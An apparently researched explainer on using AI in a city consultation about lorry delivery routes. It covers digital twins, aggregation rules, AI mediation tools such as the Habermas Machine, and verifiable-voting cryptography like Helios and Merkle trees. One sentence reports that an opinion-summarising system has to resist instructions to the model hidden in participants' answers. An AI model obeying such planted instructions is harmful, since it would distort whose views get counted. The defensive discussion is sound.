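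The city can avoid the problem by using individual records, counting each person's scores once and using groups only to report the results, preferably under several groupings. This needs no AI model for options that people have already scored. For option D, the city could predict each person's score separately and publish the spread of predictions as well as the average.

Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, applies a similar approach to Swiss political parties. He builds an agent for each member of parliament from their legislative record and links the agents of each party, so that the party's model keeps the differences between its members. He notes that a group model is harder to evaluate than an individual's twin, whose answers that person can compare with her own, because the group model has to combine conflicting views without losing the differences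 between them.

A group agent could still pass a useful test. The city could withhold some members' scores from the agent, have it predict how widely those scores vary, and publish its errors for tenants, owners, shift workers and other groups.

### Consent, correction and withdrawal

Someone who scores three delivery plans has not agreed to let a model of her, or "twin", answer other questions on her behalf. The city should ask for that consent separately and say which questions the twin may answer, for how long, and with which language model. Participants in Park and colleagues' study agreed only to academic use of their interviews, so nobody may sell twins built from them. People who refuse a twin should still be able to take part in the consultation.

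A twin can also be nearly as accurate with much less personal information. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell from 69.4% to 67.1%. A city writing a rule about lorries has no good reason to collect two-hour life stories when a few questions about sleep, work and shopping would probably be more relevant.

Before the city uses a predicted score, the participant should see it with the answers that led to it, and be able to accept it, change it or delete the twin. For a random sample of participants, the city should ask for their own score before revealing the prediction, because people who see the prediction first may just accept it, as the Scottish officials may have done with the labels from Consult.

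How easily she can withdraw depends on how the twin was built. If it is a prompt containing her answers, the city can remove the twin by deleting them. If the city fine-tuned a model on her answers, it has to retrain the model without them, because deleting the records does not remove their effect. A fine-tuned model was the most accurate in the Park study, at 75.2%, but for a single rule, a gain of 2.4 points over the combined twin hardly justifies making withdrawal so difficult.

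Personas offer none of these protections, because a description such as "a 45-year-old tenant" can be used without anyone's consent and nobody is in a position to correct it.

The system should also report how uncertain its predictions are. One easy check is to present the options in a different order and mark the prediction as uncertain if it changes. The city can also have the model give a probability with each answer and compare these probabilities with real answers. If the model gives 80% to a hundred answers, about 80 of them should be right. The city can't trust the stated probabilities without this comparison, since the British transport department's models gave very high probabilities even to their wrong labels.

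The city then needs a rule for when to ask people directly. Suppose the twins' average rating for electric lorries is half a point higher than for B. If earlier tests showed that the twins' averages are usually wrong by about a point, that lead is very weak evidence that people prefer electric lorries. Asking 100 randomly chosen participants would typically give an average within about 0.3 points of the true one, and would cost less than building a thousand twins. The city could use unconfirmed predictions to help decide which new options deserve another vote, but it should not count them as votes.

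## Combining many preferences into one recommendation

The scores in the delivery example do not determine a winner by themselves. The city also needs an aggregation rule, and reasonable rules disagree about the same thousand submissions:

| Rule | A: one street | B: five streets | C: ban | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count first choices | 900 | 0 | 100 | A |
| Add up the scores | 5,800 | 6,040 | 5,400 | B |
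| Take the median score | 6 | 5.8 | 5.5 | A |
| Compare the lowest group averages | 0 | 5.8 | 0 | B |
| Count first choices, weighted by stake | 1,400 | 0 | 1,000 | A |

Like a ranking, a count of first choices does not reflect how strongly people feel. Adding up the scores takes this into account. Replacing B with A would lower the total score from the street's residents by 600 points and raise the total from everyone else by 360, so B wins by 240.

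The median is the middle score when all thousand are in order. Bachmann and colleagues suggest median-based procedures for setting numerical thresholds, because a few extreme or tactical answers hardly change a median. For the same reason, the street's residents have almost no effect on it. If they all raised their score for A from 0 to 5, A's median would still be 6.

The city could also judge each option by the average score from the group that likes it least. That average is 0 for A and C, and 5.8 for B. This rule protects small groups but risks giving a veto to any group the city recognises. If five newspaper couriers counted as a separate group and all gave B a score of 0, the three options would tie at 0.

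Weighting people by what they have at stake, an idea similar to one Hofweber and colleagues use in their power-plant example, can still fail to protect the street. Suppose the city weights each first choice by the gap between that person's best and worst scores. The street's residents have a gap of 10, so their hundred first choices give C 1,000. The delivery workers and shopkeepers also have a gap of 10, which gives A 1,000, and the other residents' small gaps of 0.5 add another 400. A wins with 1,400, which sends all the lorries down one street.

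The weights don't help because B is nobody's first choice, and first choices don't show which compromises people could accept. If the city applies the same weights to the full scores, B wins with 16,320 points against 12,400 for A and 12,200 for C. The city could also give weight only to lost sleep, which would favour the street, but it would then be deciding for itself that sleep matters more than wages.

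### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can have every property we would want. Suppose there are at least three options, and the rule has to turn any possible set of individual rankings into one overall ranking. Three further requirements seem modest:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of two options depends only on how people rank those two, so a third option cannot reverse it.
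- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Arrow showed that no rule can meet all of these requirements. The difficulty arises when, for example, 300 people rank the options A, B, C, another 300 rank them B, C, A, and another 300 rank them C, A, B. Then 600 of the 900 prefer A to B, 600 prefer B to C, and 600 prefer C to A. Whichever option the city chooses, two thirds of the people would have preferred the same alternative.

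This doesn't happen in the delivery example, where 900 people submit the same ranking. The theorem means only that every ranking rule fails for some sets of preferences.

### Comparing one person's 10 with another's

Arrow's theorem applies to rankings, so a city can avoid it by adding up scores instead. But the city then has to assume that a point reflects the same strength of preference for everyone. The essay *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* calls it questionable to weigh the strength of one person's preference directly against another's.

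The city might try to treat everyone alike by stretching each person's scores so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 10. The other residents' scores of 6, 5.8 and 5.5 would become 10, 6 and 0. A would then win with 9,000 points, ahead of B with 6,200 and C with 1,000. Both methods treat people equally in some sense, the first by using everyone's scores as given and the second by giving everyone the same range. The city cannot tell from the scores alone which method is right.

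Other evidence can help. If noise measurements show that A would wake the street's residents several times a night, and the other residents would notice almost no difference between the options, the city has a good reason to take the original scores seriously.

### Testing what a rule does with people's input

No rule has every desirable property, so the city has to decide which properties matter most. Bachmann and colleagues offer a way to make that decision precise. They treat an AI system as a function that takes a situation and everyone's stated preferences and returns an outcome, then ask which requirements from voting theory the function meets.

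One requirement is that the system treats all participants equally. A system that ignores everybody also meets this requirement, and it rules out giving more weight to people whom the decision affects more. Another requirement is that taking part never gives anyone a worse outcome by their own standards. Adding up participants' scores always meets this requirement if people score honestly. A system that also uses submissions for other purposes might not, for example if it used noise complaints to infer which residents were least likely to sue.

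A third requirement, Pareto efficiency, forbids choosing an option if another is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. It excludes none of the three delivery options, because for any two of them, some participants prefer one and some prefer the other. As Bachmann and colleagues point out, an efficient outcome can still be terrible for everyone except one person.

The city can prove which requirements a published formula meets, but it can only test a language model by running many cases and counting the failures. As one check, Bachmann and colleagues propose comparing the recommendation with the one the system makes when it receives no preferences. If everyone would prefer the one made without preferences, collecting their input has made the result worse.

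### Sharing a budget in equal parts

All the rules so far choose one winner for everybody. A city that funds several projects can instead choose different projects for different groups. Under the usual method of participatory budgeting, the city funds the most popular project, then the next most popular one it can still afford, and so on. The method of equal shares gives each voter an equal imaginary share of the budget, and voters who support the same project pool their shares to fund it.

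Suppose 100 people decide how to spend €10,000, so each controls €100:

| Project | Cost | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| New town square | €9,000 | 60 people |
| Street trees | €3,000 | 50 of those 60 |
| Benches | €2,000 | the same 50 |
| Homework club | €2,400 | the other 40 |
| Repair café | €1,600 | the same 40 |

The usual method funds the square, and the remaining €1,000 is too little for anything else. Sixty people get a project they support and 40 get none.

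Under equal shares, the square's 60 supporters have only €6,000 between them, so they cannot fund it. Fifty of them pay €60 each for the trees and €40 each for the benches. The other 40 people pay €60 each for the homework club and €40 each for the café. Now 90 people get something they support, although the most popular project is not funded. The ten people who wanted only the square get nothing, and their €1,000 is left over.

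In practice, a project's supporters may have different amounts left to spend. According to *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (2023), the method rules out any project whose supporters can't afford it together. It then funds the project whose cost can be spread most evenly among its supporters, deducts their payments and repeats the process.

### Equal shares in Aarau

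The Swiss town of Aarau used the method in 2023 for its Stadtidee ("city idea") project, which Hofweber and colleagues name as one model for collecting input. The project had a budget of 50,000 Swiss francs. Residents proposed more than 161 ideas, and 33 went to a vote. Each voter distributed ten points among at least three projects. Of 14,310 eligible people, 1,703 voted (Pournaras, 2025, *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience*).

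Equal shares funded 17 projects, while the usual method would have funded seven. It dropped the third and sixth most popular projects, which were expensive, and added 12 cheaper ones. By Pournaras's count, this satisfied the preferences of 75% of citizens instead of 50%. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023) describes how the town's website explained the method before the vote and afterwards showed how the money was divided between districts. Every district received something, which would not have happened under the usual method.

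After the vote, 26% more people preferred the new voting methods than before, and 44% more considered them fairer. This is encouraging, but only 808 people answered the later survey, compared with 3,593 before the vote, and they may have been unusually interested. Pournaras, one of Hofweber's co-authors, took part in the research and strongly advocates such methods.

The people of Aarau knew the rule before they proposed projects, which may have changed what they proposed. Relative to the budget, the average proposal cost 48% less than is typical under the usual method. Some of that gap may come from other differences between Aarau and the places it was compared with, but people have a reason to propose cheaper projects when expensive ones need more support.

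Equal shares puts large projects at a disadvantage. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises* (2024) applied the method to past votes and found that it was likely to drop some of the four most popular projects. Pournaras reports that it shifts results away from infrastructure and sustainable development towards welfare, education and culture. He suggests splitting large projects into stages, such as building a network of cycle lanes over several years.

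Equal shares also makes the result easier to explain to each participant, because the calculation records what her share paid for. *Komitee Equal Shares* (Yang and Scheurer, 2025) uses these records to produce "voting receipts" that explain an allocation. These receipts show how the rule used a vote, unlike those in the delivery example.

The choice of rule may limit the effect of inaccurate AI predictions. Pournaras describes a study that used more than 50,000 AI personas to predict the choices of people who had not voted, in 363 scenarios based on participatory budgeting and national elections. Inaccurate predictions changed the winners less under proportional rules such as equal shares than under the usual rule. But the study found that AI representation could not replace real participation.

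### Why one indivisible rule is harder

Equal shares works best when there are many small things to fund. If the city treated each delivery option as a project costing the whole budget, only an option that everyone supported could win. The 900 people who put A first would control only 90% of the money, which is not enough to fund it.

The city could still divide up some of the consequences. If it chose B and set aside €200,000 to reduce noise, each of the thousand participants would control €200. The hundred residents of the street in option A could then spend €20,000 on insulating their bedrooms, whatever the other 900 wanted.

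The system could also balance interests across several rules. Bachmann and colleagues discuss the principle that a group should be able to influence at least the same share of decisions as its share of stakeholders. The street's residents, who are a tenth of the participants, would then prevail on about one decision in ten. They may still be dissatisfied if they lose on lorries and win on the colour of the bus shelters, so the principle needs a measure of how much each decision matters to each group.

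### Letting a language model write the options

The city wrote options A, B and C. Language models can also draft new options from what people say, which might produce a compromise no official had considered. The drafting system then needs its own aggregation rule.

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that turns many written opinions into a short list of statements. Suppose it has to represent 100 people with five statements. A language model drafts a statement that about 20 people should all rate highly. The system assigns it to the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings, then repeats the process with the remaining 80 until everyone has a statement.

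This mathematically guarantees that if 20 or more people would all rate some possible statement as excellent, at least one of them is assigned a statement she rates as excellent. The guarantee is modest, because the others might still be dissatisfied. It also assumes that the model always finds the best statement and predicts every rating correctly. In tests, GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6.

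In August 2024 Fish and colleagues tried the system on abortion policy. They collected opinions from 100 US residents, generated five statements, and showed these to another 100 residents. They then assigned 20 of the new participants to each statement, choosing the assignment that gave the highest ratings. Eighty-four of the new participants said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well".

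That result is partly due to the matching, since people are more likely to find a good fit among five statements than if there is only one. A much simpler method did almost as well. When the researchers gave GPT-4o all the opinions and asked for five statements directly, 78 people gave their statement one of the top two ratings. The elaborate procedure therefore added little measured satisfaction in this trial, though its logic is published and people can check it.

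Fish and colleagues say their system will not be ready for important decisions until it can resist instructions to the model hidden in participants' answers and researchers have studied its biases. They also propose a check that does not rely on the model. Participants would vote on one another's original statements as well as the list of generated ones. The organisers would reject the list if the votes showed that a large enough group agreed on a statement and every member had been given a worse one.

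The length of the list would matter to the city as much as the model does. With a thousand participants and five statements, only groups of at least 200 have a guaranteed claim to representation, so the street's hundred residents have none. Ten statements would lower the threshold to 100, making their group large enough. The city would still have to choose between the statements afterwards.

### The Habermas Machine

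Google DeepMind developed the Habermas Machine to find a single statement that a whole group can support. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested it with 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of about five.

As in the discussions that Jarrett and colleagues used, group members write their opinions, criticise a draft statement and then see a revised draft. For each draft, one language model writes many possible statements and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines these predicted rankings and shows the group the top statements, which the members then rank themselves.

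The Habermas Machine combines people's rankings using the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs. This matters because many drafts are nearly identical. Suppose three of five people favour a compromise that appears in three wordings, and each puts a different wording first. If the system counted only first choices, a rival statement with two supporters would win. In pairwise comparisons, each wording of the compromise beats the rival by three votes to two.

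To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six. They trained one member of each group as the mediator and promised that person a bonus for writing popular statements. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the system would outperform an experienced mediator.

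In other groups, discussion through the system increased agreement by about eight percentage points, measured as the gap between the shares of members on each side of a question. Only reading one another's opinions did not increase agreement. The system's statements also reflected minority views as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29% of a divided group on average, and in an analysis of the texts, their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. But people's own views shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

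These results come from small groups, but the city has a thousand participants. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* warns that a system seeking approval from a very large group might produce short, bland statements, and that human reviewers would struggle to tell whether a summary of a thousand opinions was accurate. It suggests dividing the participants into 100 groups of ten, finding a statement for each group, and then combining the statements in stages. People could check the text at every stage.

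But if the city formed those groups at random, each would have on average only one resident of the affected street. If the group's statement left out that resident's objection, the later stages would never receive it. The city could reduce this risk by giving the street's residents some groups of their own, and by requiring every statement to list the group's unresolved objections.

The Habermas Machine also does not check facts, so a group with a false belief about lorry noise may agree on a statement based on it. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships involved in democratic participation. People who exchange views only through a software mediator have less opportunity to build trust, which a city may need when it enforces an unpopular rule.

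Participants can also agree on a text without agreeing on a rule. They may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. Nearly everyone might accept "Deliveries should continue, but no street should carry an unfair share", but that doesn't settle how many lorries may use which streets. The city could use either system to draft a precise option D, check that it is lawful and practical, and then ask people to score it alongside the other options.

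### Fixing the rule in advance

As with the definition of who may take part, officials who choose the aggregation rule after seeing the scores can choose the result. They can get A or B by picking a rule from the table. To get C, they could count each resident of the affected street three times, on the grounds that these people would live with all the noise under option A. The totals would then be 5,800 for A, 7,240 for B and 7,400 for C. Each of these rules has a reasonable justification, so outsiders would struggle to prove that officials had started from the result they wanted.

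The city should publish its rule for combining scores and any group weights before submissions open, with a worked example that anyone can reproduce. It also has to say how it will break ties and what it will do with a form that scores only two of the options. If it treats the missing score as 0, people who leave an unfamiliar option blank will count as its strongest opponents.

The same announcement should include any legal limits, which may protect the street better than any of the weights. If noise law rules out A, B wins under every rule in the table at the start of this section. Announcing such a limit early also keeps people from debating an option the city could never adopt. If the city announces it only after A has won, the 900 people who put A first may suspect that officials invented it.

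Someone still has to choose the rule for combining preferences. The city could ask participants, but it would then need a rule for counting their answers. An elected council could choose instead, after a public discussion of examples with invented figures. This would let people argue about fairness before they know which rule favours their side. Even then, the choice will never be completely neutral, because the street's residents can guess that counting first choices will hurt them.

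The city should apply the announced rule and also publish the results that the main alternative rules would have given. Aarau similarly reported that the usual method would have funded seven projects instead of 17. If all the rules give the same result, people who dislike it have less reason to blame the method. In the delivery case the results differ, so the city would have to explain to 900 people why their first choice lost. It could say that A would have concentrated the noise on 100 people to give most of the others an improvement of 0.2 points.

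## Proving that a submission was received and counted

If the city publishes its aggregation rule and the scores, anyone can repeat its calculation, but only with the scores the city chooses to publish. Suppose the city leaves out the scores of 41 of the street's hundred residents. B then gets 5,794 points instead of 6,040, so A wins with its 5,800 and all the lorries go down the residents' street. Repeating the calculation would not reveal the omission, because the published scores still add up correctly.

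Hofweber and colleagues do not say how people could check that their preferences were included in a recommendation. Computer scientists have solved much of this problem for online voting and website security, and a city could use their methods.

### A hash as a receipt

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character code from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same code, and a file that differs by one digit gives a very different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code.

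The resident who enters 0, 6 and 10 can therefore keep the hash of her submission as a receipt. If the city's record later reads 5, 6 and 10, the record's hash will not match her receipt.

However, a hash of the scores alone would reveal them. With whole numbers there are only 1,331 ways to score three options, so a neighbour who saw her receipt could hash each one and quickly find the scores that match. Her phone should add a long random number to the scores before it computes the hash. The city should also sign the receipt digitally, with a code that only the city can produce and anyone can check. Otherwise people could forge receipts and accuse the city of losing submissions, and the city could dismiss a genuine receipt as a forgery.

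The participation platform Decidim already shows a hash, which it calls a fingerprint, for every proposal. The site normally displays earlier versions of a text, but an administrator could still change the text directly in the database. Decidim's manual page *Fingerprint* describes the hash as an informal receipt that lets participants detect such a change.

Decidim's fingerprint helps only people who saved it, because the program computes the fingerprint from whatever text it receives. After a secret edit, the site would presumably show a new fingerprint that matches the new text. The manual also directs users to a website that computes MD5, a different kind of hash from the one Decidim uses. Anyone who followed the instructions exactly would get the wrong code and might wrongly suspect tampering.

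An outside group could save the fingerprints on everyone's behalf. The French town of Colombes runs a Decidim site that lets other programs fetch each fingerprint together with the text it was made from. A residents' association could download both every night and check for changes.

### A public list in a Merkle tree

A receipt shows what the city received, but the submission could still be missing from the calculation. The city should therefore publish a list of all receipts and calculate the result only from submissions on that list. The list should be append-only, meaning the city can add entries but not change or remove them. If a participant revises her scores, the city adds a new entry and counts the latest one.

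A participant could download the whole list and search for her receipt, but this is tedious when the list has several million entries. A Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs, makes the check much shorter.

A list might hold four receipts, belonging to Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan. The city joins Ana's and Ben's receipts and computes the hash of the pair, then does the same for Cleo's and Dan's. It joins the two hashes, computes the hash of the result, called the root, and publishes it. Changing any receipt would change the hash of its pair and therefore the root.

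Cleo can check that her receipt is in the tree without seeing Ana's or Ben's. She needs only two hashes from the city, Dan's receipt and the hash for Ana and Ben. She combines her receipt with Dan's, combines the result with the hash for Ana and Ben, and compares the outcome with the published root. If they match, her receipt is in the tree.

Each further level doubles the number of entries but adds only one hash to the check. Checking one entry among a thousand takes about 10 hashes, and checking one among a million takes about 20. An app can do this in a fraction of a second.

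### Making sure that everyone sees the same list

A dishonest city could show the resident a tree that contains her receipt and give auditors another tree without it. Her check would succeed because the root on her screen covers her receipt, but nobody else would be using that root.

Web browsers face a similar problem because they rely on certificates to tell a bank's website from an imitation, and a company that issues certificates might issue a false one by mistake or under pressure. Certificate Transparency records certificates in public append-only logs built as Merkle trees. Each log's operator signs the root of its tree, and independent monitors read the logs. Anyone who has two contradictory roots signed by the same operator can prove that it cheated. The operator can also supply a few hashes to prove that yesterday's list is the beginning of today's, so it cannot remove an old entry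 undetected.

The city could do the same with less equipment. Every evening it could sign the current root and send it to the residents' association, the hauliers' association and a local newspaper. These groups disagree about lorries, so they are unlikely to help the city hide a second list. The root is 64 characters long, so the newspaper could print it.

The city might also accept a submission and never put it on the list. Certificate Transparency deals with a similar problem by having the log operator sign a promise to add a certificate within a fixed time. If the resident's receipt includes a signed promise to put the submission on the public list by Friday, and the submission is not there on Saturday, the receipt is evidence against the city.

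### Verifiable voting

The simplest public list would show everyone's scores in plain numbers next to their receipts. People could then add up the scores, much as outsiders can rerun Community Notes, the annotation system of the social network X, from its published data. But anyone who learned a participant's receipt could read her scores, and she could use it to prove her answers to someone paying for them. Verifiable voting systems let people check the result without revealing individual answers.

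A verifiable voting system has to show that each vote meets three conditions. A vote is cast as intended if the encrypted ballot contains the voter's choice, recorded as cast if the public list contains the ballot she sent, and tallied as recorded if the ballots on the list are counted correctly in the result. Voters can check their own ballots, which is called individual verifiability, and anyone can check the total, which is called universal verifiability.

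Adida's *Helios* describes a free, web-based voting system of the same name that puts an honest count ahead of secrecy. Even if all the administrators are corrupt, they cannot convincingly fake a total, but voters have to trust whoever holds the decryption keys not to read their ballots.

Encryption makes it harder for a voter to know that her ballot says what she wanted, because she cannot read it. Faulty or malicious software might encrypt 10, 6 and 0 when she entered 0, 6 and 10. Helios addresses this with the Benaloh challenge, named after the cryptographer Josh Benaloh. In the delivery example it would work like this:

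1. The resident enters her scores. The software encrypts them and shows her the hash of the encrypted form.
2. She decides whether to submit this form or challenge it.
3. If she challenges it, the software reveals the random numbers it used for the encryption. With these, a separate program repeats the encryption and compares the hashes.
4. The software discards the challenged form, because its contents are no longer secret. She prepares a new one and decides again.

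The software has to finalise the encrypted form before the voter indicates whether she will challenge it, so any alteration could be detected. Voters log in to Helios only when they submit, so an auditor with no right to vote can also test the software, and the software cannot identify auditors by name.

*Ballot Casting Assurance via Voter-Initiated Poll Station Auditing* (Benaloh, 2007) suggests that checking every form may be neither practical nor necessary. The number of challenges needed depends on how close the result is. In the delivery example, altering 25 forms from the other residents could turn a win for B into a win for A. If participants challenge 5% of forms at random, they have a 72% chance of catching at least one of the 25, and this rises to 93% if they challenge 10%.

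The challenges have to be unpredictable. If everybody challenged the first form and submitted the second, malicious software would alter only the second. The separate program should also run on another device, because a virus on the resident's computer could change her scores and then fake the check.

### Adding up encrypted scores

Helios originally shuffled the encrypted ballots before decrypting them one by one. A later version adds up the ballots while they are still encrypted (homomorphic tallying). This works because multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents, so 2⁶ × 2¹⁰ = 2¹⁶.

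The system stores a score of 6 as the sixth power of a fixed number, multiplied by a random-looking factor that hides it. Anyone can multiply the thousand encrypted scores for option B and obtain the encrypted total. The people who hold the decryption key, called trustees, then remove the combined factor from this one number and find 6,040. They never have to decrypt an individual score. (The real calculation uses very large numbers, and the city would count in tenths of a point to allow for decimals.)

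Because the scores are encrypted, nobody could see if a participant gave A 251 points instead of 10, which would put A ahead by a single point. Each ballot therefore comes with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Helios requires a proof that every encrypted answer is either 0 or 1. The city would need a longer proof that each score is between 0 and 10.

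The shuffle in the first version of Helios shows how such a proof can work. The server takes the encrypted ballots, changes their appearance by encrypting them again, and publishes them in a new order. To prove that it has not replaced any, it makes a second shuffle of the original ballots. A random choice then decides whether it must reveal how it got from the originals to the second shuffle or how the second shuffle corresponds to the published one. If the server has replaced a ballot, at least one of these links is false, so it has at most a 50% chance of escaping detection. After 20 tests, that chance is less than one in a million. Neither link alone shows which original ballot became which published ballot.

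In practice the server computes the random choices from a hash of all the extra shuffles, so that outsiders can check the proof later without taking part. A cheating server could keep making new shuffles until the hash produced choices that let it pass. A computer can easily make a million attempts, so the system needs many more than 20 tests.

The city's choice of aggregation rule determines which method it can use. Homomorphic tallying is enough for adding up scores. Calculating a median requires the individual numbers, so the city would have to shuffle and then decrypt them. It should shuffle the scores for each option separately, because otherwise someone who knows that her neighbour entered 3.7, 8.2 and 1.4 could recognise the combination.

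### A university election with Helios

The Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium used Helios to elect its president in March 2009. Adida, de Marneffe and colleagues report in *Electing a University President using Open-Audit Voting* that about 5,000 of 25,000 eligible people registered and almost 4,000 voted in each round. In the first round, the leader missed an absolute majority by fewer than two weighted votes. An independent company checked the count with a program it had written, and people accepted the result without a recount.

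The university gave different weights to the votes of professors, other staff, researchers and students, and its rules required the result within each group to stay secret. Even with encrypted ballots, an exact total could reveal those results. Suppose a professor's vote counts 1,000, a student's counts 1, and fewer than 1,000 students voted. A candidate with 37,052 points must then have received votes from 37 professors and 52 students. The organisers rounded the weights so that about 100,000 different combinations could produce each total, with an error of less than 0.01%. A city that weights stakeholder groups and publishes exact totals could likewise reveal how each group answered.

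Participants also had to trust some people. Trustees from different parts of the university created their keys on laptops without hard drives, using software that outside experts had inspected. Most trustees could not judge this software themselves. Adida and colleagues do not recommend this version of Helios for large government elections, where someone might write a virus specifically to change votes.

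### The election that had to be rerun

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main professional body for encryption researchers, uses Helios for its elections. From 17 October to 16 November 2025, its members voted on three directors and four officers. Three trustees each held a key, and decrypting the totals required all three keys. One trustee, Moti Yung, had lost his key, so the totals could not be decrypted.

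Turner's *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* reports that the association could not recover the result, so it cancelled the election and started again on 21 November with the same candidates and voter list. The association called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake", and Yung resigned as a trustee. Nobody had altered a vote. The election's public page showed which trustee's part was missing, so members could check the explanation themselves.

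The association had required all three keys so that no two trustees could read the ballots together. heise online's *WTF* points out that the cryptographers had evidently considered collusion a bigger danger than locking themselves out. For the rerun, they required any two of the three keys. If each trustee has a 2% chance of losing a key, this reduces the chance of a lockout from about 6% to about 0.1%. However, two dishonest trustees can now decrypt individual ballots.

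The Belgian university had also required every trustee's key in 2009, because a system that needed only some of the keys was harder to program safely, but it had a notary keep backup copies. A city should either require only some of the keys or keep backups, and it should have the trustees decrypt a test total before anyone submits a score. If the real total could not be decrypted, asking a thousand people to score the options again would delay the rule, and those with the least time would be the least likely to return.

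The opposite risk is that somebody breaks the encryption years later. The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026) reports that 21 cryptographers formed a group in November 2026 to advise on how to disclose and handle such breaks. There were rumours at the time that AI companies had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would defeat the widely used RSA method. Mediasat's *Cryptographers form a group to help respond if internet encryption is broken* (2026) reports that no evidence for this had been published. But an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, had already found an attack on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme under review as a US standard, and HAWK's designers withdrew it.

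The city cannot take back a public list that people have already downloaded. The Belgian university listed voters under random aliases instead of names, so that even someone who broke the encryption would not know whose vote they were reading. If the city did this too, it could delete the record linking names to aliases once the complaint period ended.

### How many people have to check

A public list reveals missing submissions only if people look for their own. Suppose the city drops 10 of 1,000 submissions and 300 randomly chosen participants check the list. Each missing submission has a 70% chance of belonging to someone who does not check, so the chance that nobody notices is about 0.7 to the power of 10, or 3%.

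This chance depends on how many people check and how many records are missing. The last column below uses the 41 deletions that would make A win:

| Share who check | Nobody notices 10 missing | Nobody notices 41 missing |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | less than 0.0001% |
| 5% | 60% | 12% |
| 1% | 90% | 66% |

In the Belgian election, about 30% of voters checked their ballots on the day set aside for it. The voters were members of a university choosing their president, and the organisers had promoted the system with demonstrations and a trial vote. The share of participants who check might well be lower in a consultation about lorries.

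*Responding to Ronald* (2007), a post on Adida's blog Benlog, argues that checking a very small percentage of receipts is enough to catch a cheating voting machine. That is true of a machine that cheats often, but changing a few dozen records may be enough to alter the result of a close contest, and if 1% of people checked their receipts, the machine would probably not be caught.

These figures also hold only if the city cannot guess who will check. If it can guess, it can drop only the submissions of people who won't check, and nobody will notice, however many others do. Older people and those who took part on paper would be obvious targets. The city could also see from a server's records who had looked up a receipt. The Belgian organisers published the complete list as a single signed file so that they could not see which votes had gone unchecked and alter them.

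Participants could leave the comparison with the final list to an ombudsman. If the system sent the ombudsman a copy of every receipt as soon as it was issued, the ombudsman could compare all thousand with the list. The receipts do not reveal the scores, so the ombudsman would not learn anyone's opinion. The participants, or at least a random sample of them, would still have to check that the ombudsman had received their copies.

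Letting voters check their votes does not seem to produce many complaints. The Belgian election had seven over two rounds. They came from people who had missed the vote and hoped to cast one late, were testing the system out of curiosity, or had mixed up their receipts. None gave reason to doubt the system. The signed receipts helped because they let voters prove a real complaint and made baseless ones easy to refute.

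People who look up their own receipts cannot tell whether the city has added fake entries. Helios can publish voters' names so that others can spot invented ones, but the Belgian university's rules kept who had voted confidential, so the election commission had to do this check. The city could let an auditor compare the number of entries with the number of access codes used and contact a sample of the people to whom those codes were issued.

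### Repeating the work of a language model

Totals are easy to check because everyone who adds up the same scores gets the same answer, but a language model may label the same letter "effect on sleep" today and "noise" tomorrow. Most models choose each word partly at random. The city can switch off this randomness, but small differences can remain because computer chips round numbers and may add them up in a different order each time. When two labels are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model produces.

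An outsider who repeats the sorting will therefore find differences even if the city was honest. Suppose 2% of labels change from one run to the next. With one label for each of 1,000 letters, the outsider should expect about 20 differences. If officials had secretly changed five labels, there would be about 25, which is within the normal variation. Running the model many times on a disputed letter is more informative. If it assigns "effect on sleep" in all 20 attempts and the city's record does not have that label, the city should explain the discrepancy.

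Outsiders can repeat the work only if the city uses a fixed version of the model. A company may update or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, which would make this impossible. With an open-weight model, whose internal numbers (weights) anyone can download, the city can keep a copy of the file and publish its hash.

The city should also save the exact prompt (including the list of themes), the settings, the text of every letter, the model's output and any later correction by an official. If the tool shuffles the letters, as the UK Department for Transport's does, the city should record their order too. If the city adds a hash of each record to the public list on the same day, it cannot change the records later without detection. Under the US Department of Transportation's policy of deleting prompts after seven days, outsiders could not check any of this unless an employee had saved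 the prompt as an official record.

Letters often contain names, addresses or medical details, so the city cannot publish all of them in full. Removing these details may change the model's answer, so an auditor with access to the originals should rerun the model on a random sample of them. The public can do the same with letters whose writers agreed to publication.

### Mathematical proofs of what a model did

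Outsiders cannot rerun the model themselves if the company keeps the weights secret. A zero-knowledge proof could show that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input without revealing the weights. Checking such a proof takes seconds or less, but producing one has been extremely slow.

In late 2025 *DiFR* (2025) called these proofs impractical for real use. It cited a system by Chen and colleagues that needed 2,646 seconds (44 minutes) for each token (a word or part of a word) from a model with 7 billion parameters (weights). It also repeated an estimate that a second system, zkLLM, would take 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer. That estimate assumes a separate 803-second proof for every token, but the 803 seconds appear to cover one pass over about 2,000 tokens. If so, proofs would take far less time for sorting letters, where the model reads a lot and writes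 only a few words.

Two papers from the autumn of 2026 show how widely the cost now varies. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) tested a system called DeepProve on small, old models and ordinary processors. *Sable* (2026) presents a faster method that runs on a graphics card. Dividing each reported time by the number of tokens gives a rough comparison:

| Proof system | Model | Parameters | Proving time per token |
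|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B | 7 billion | 2,646 seconds |
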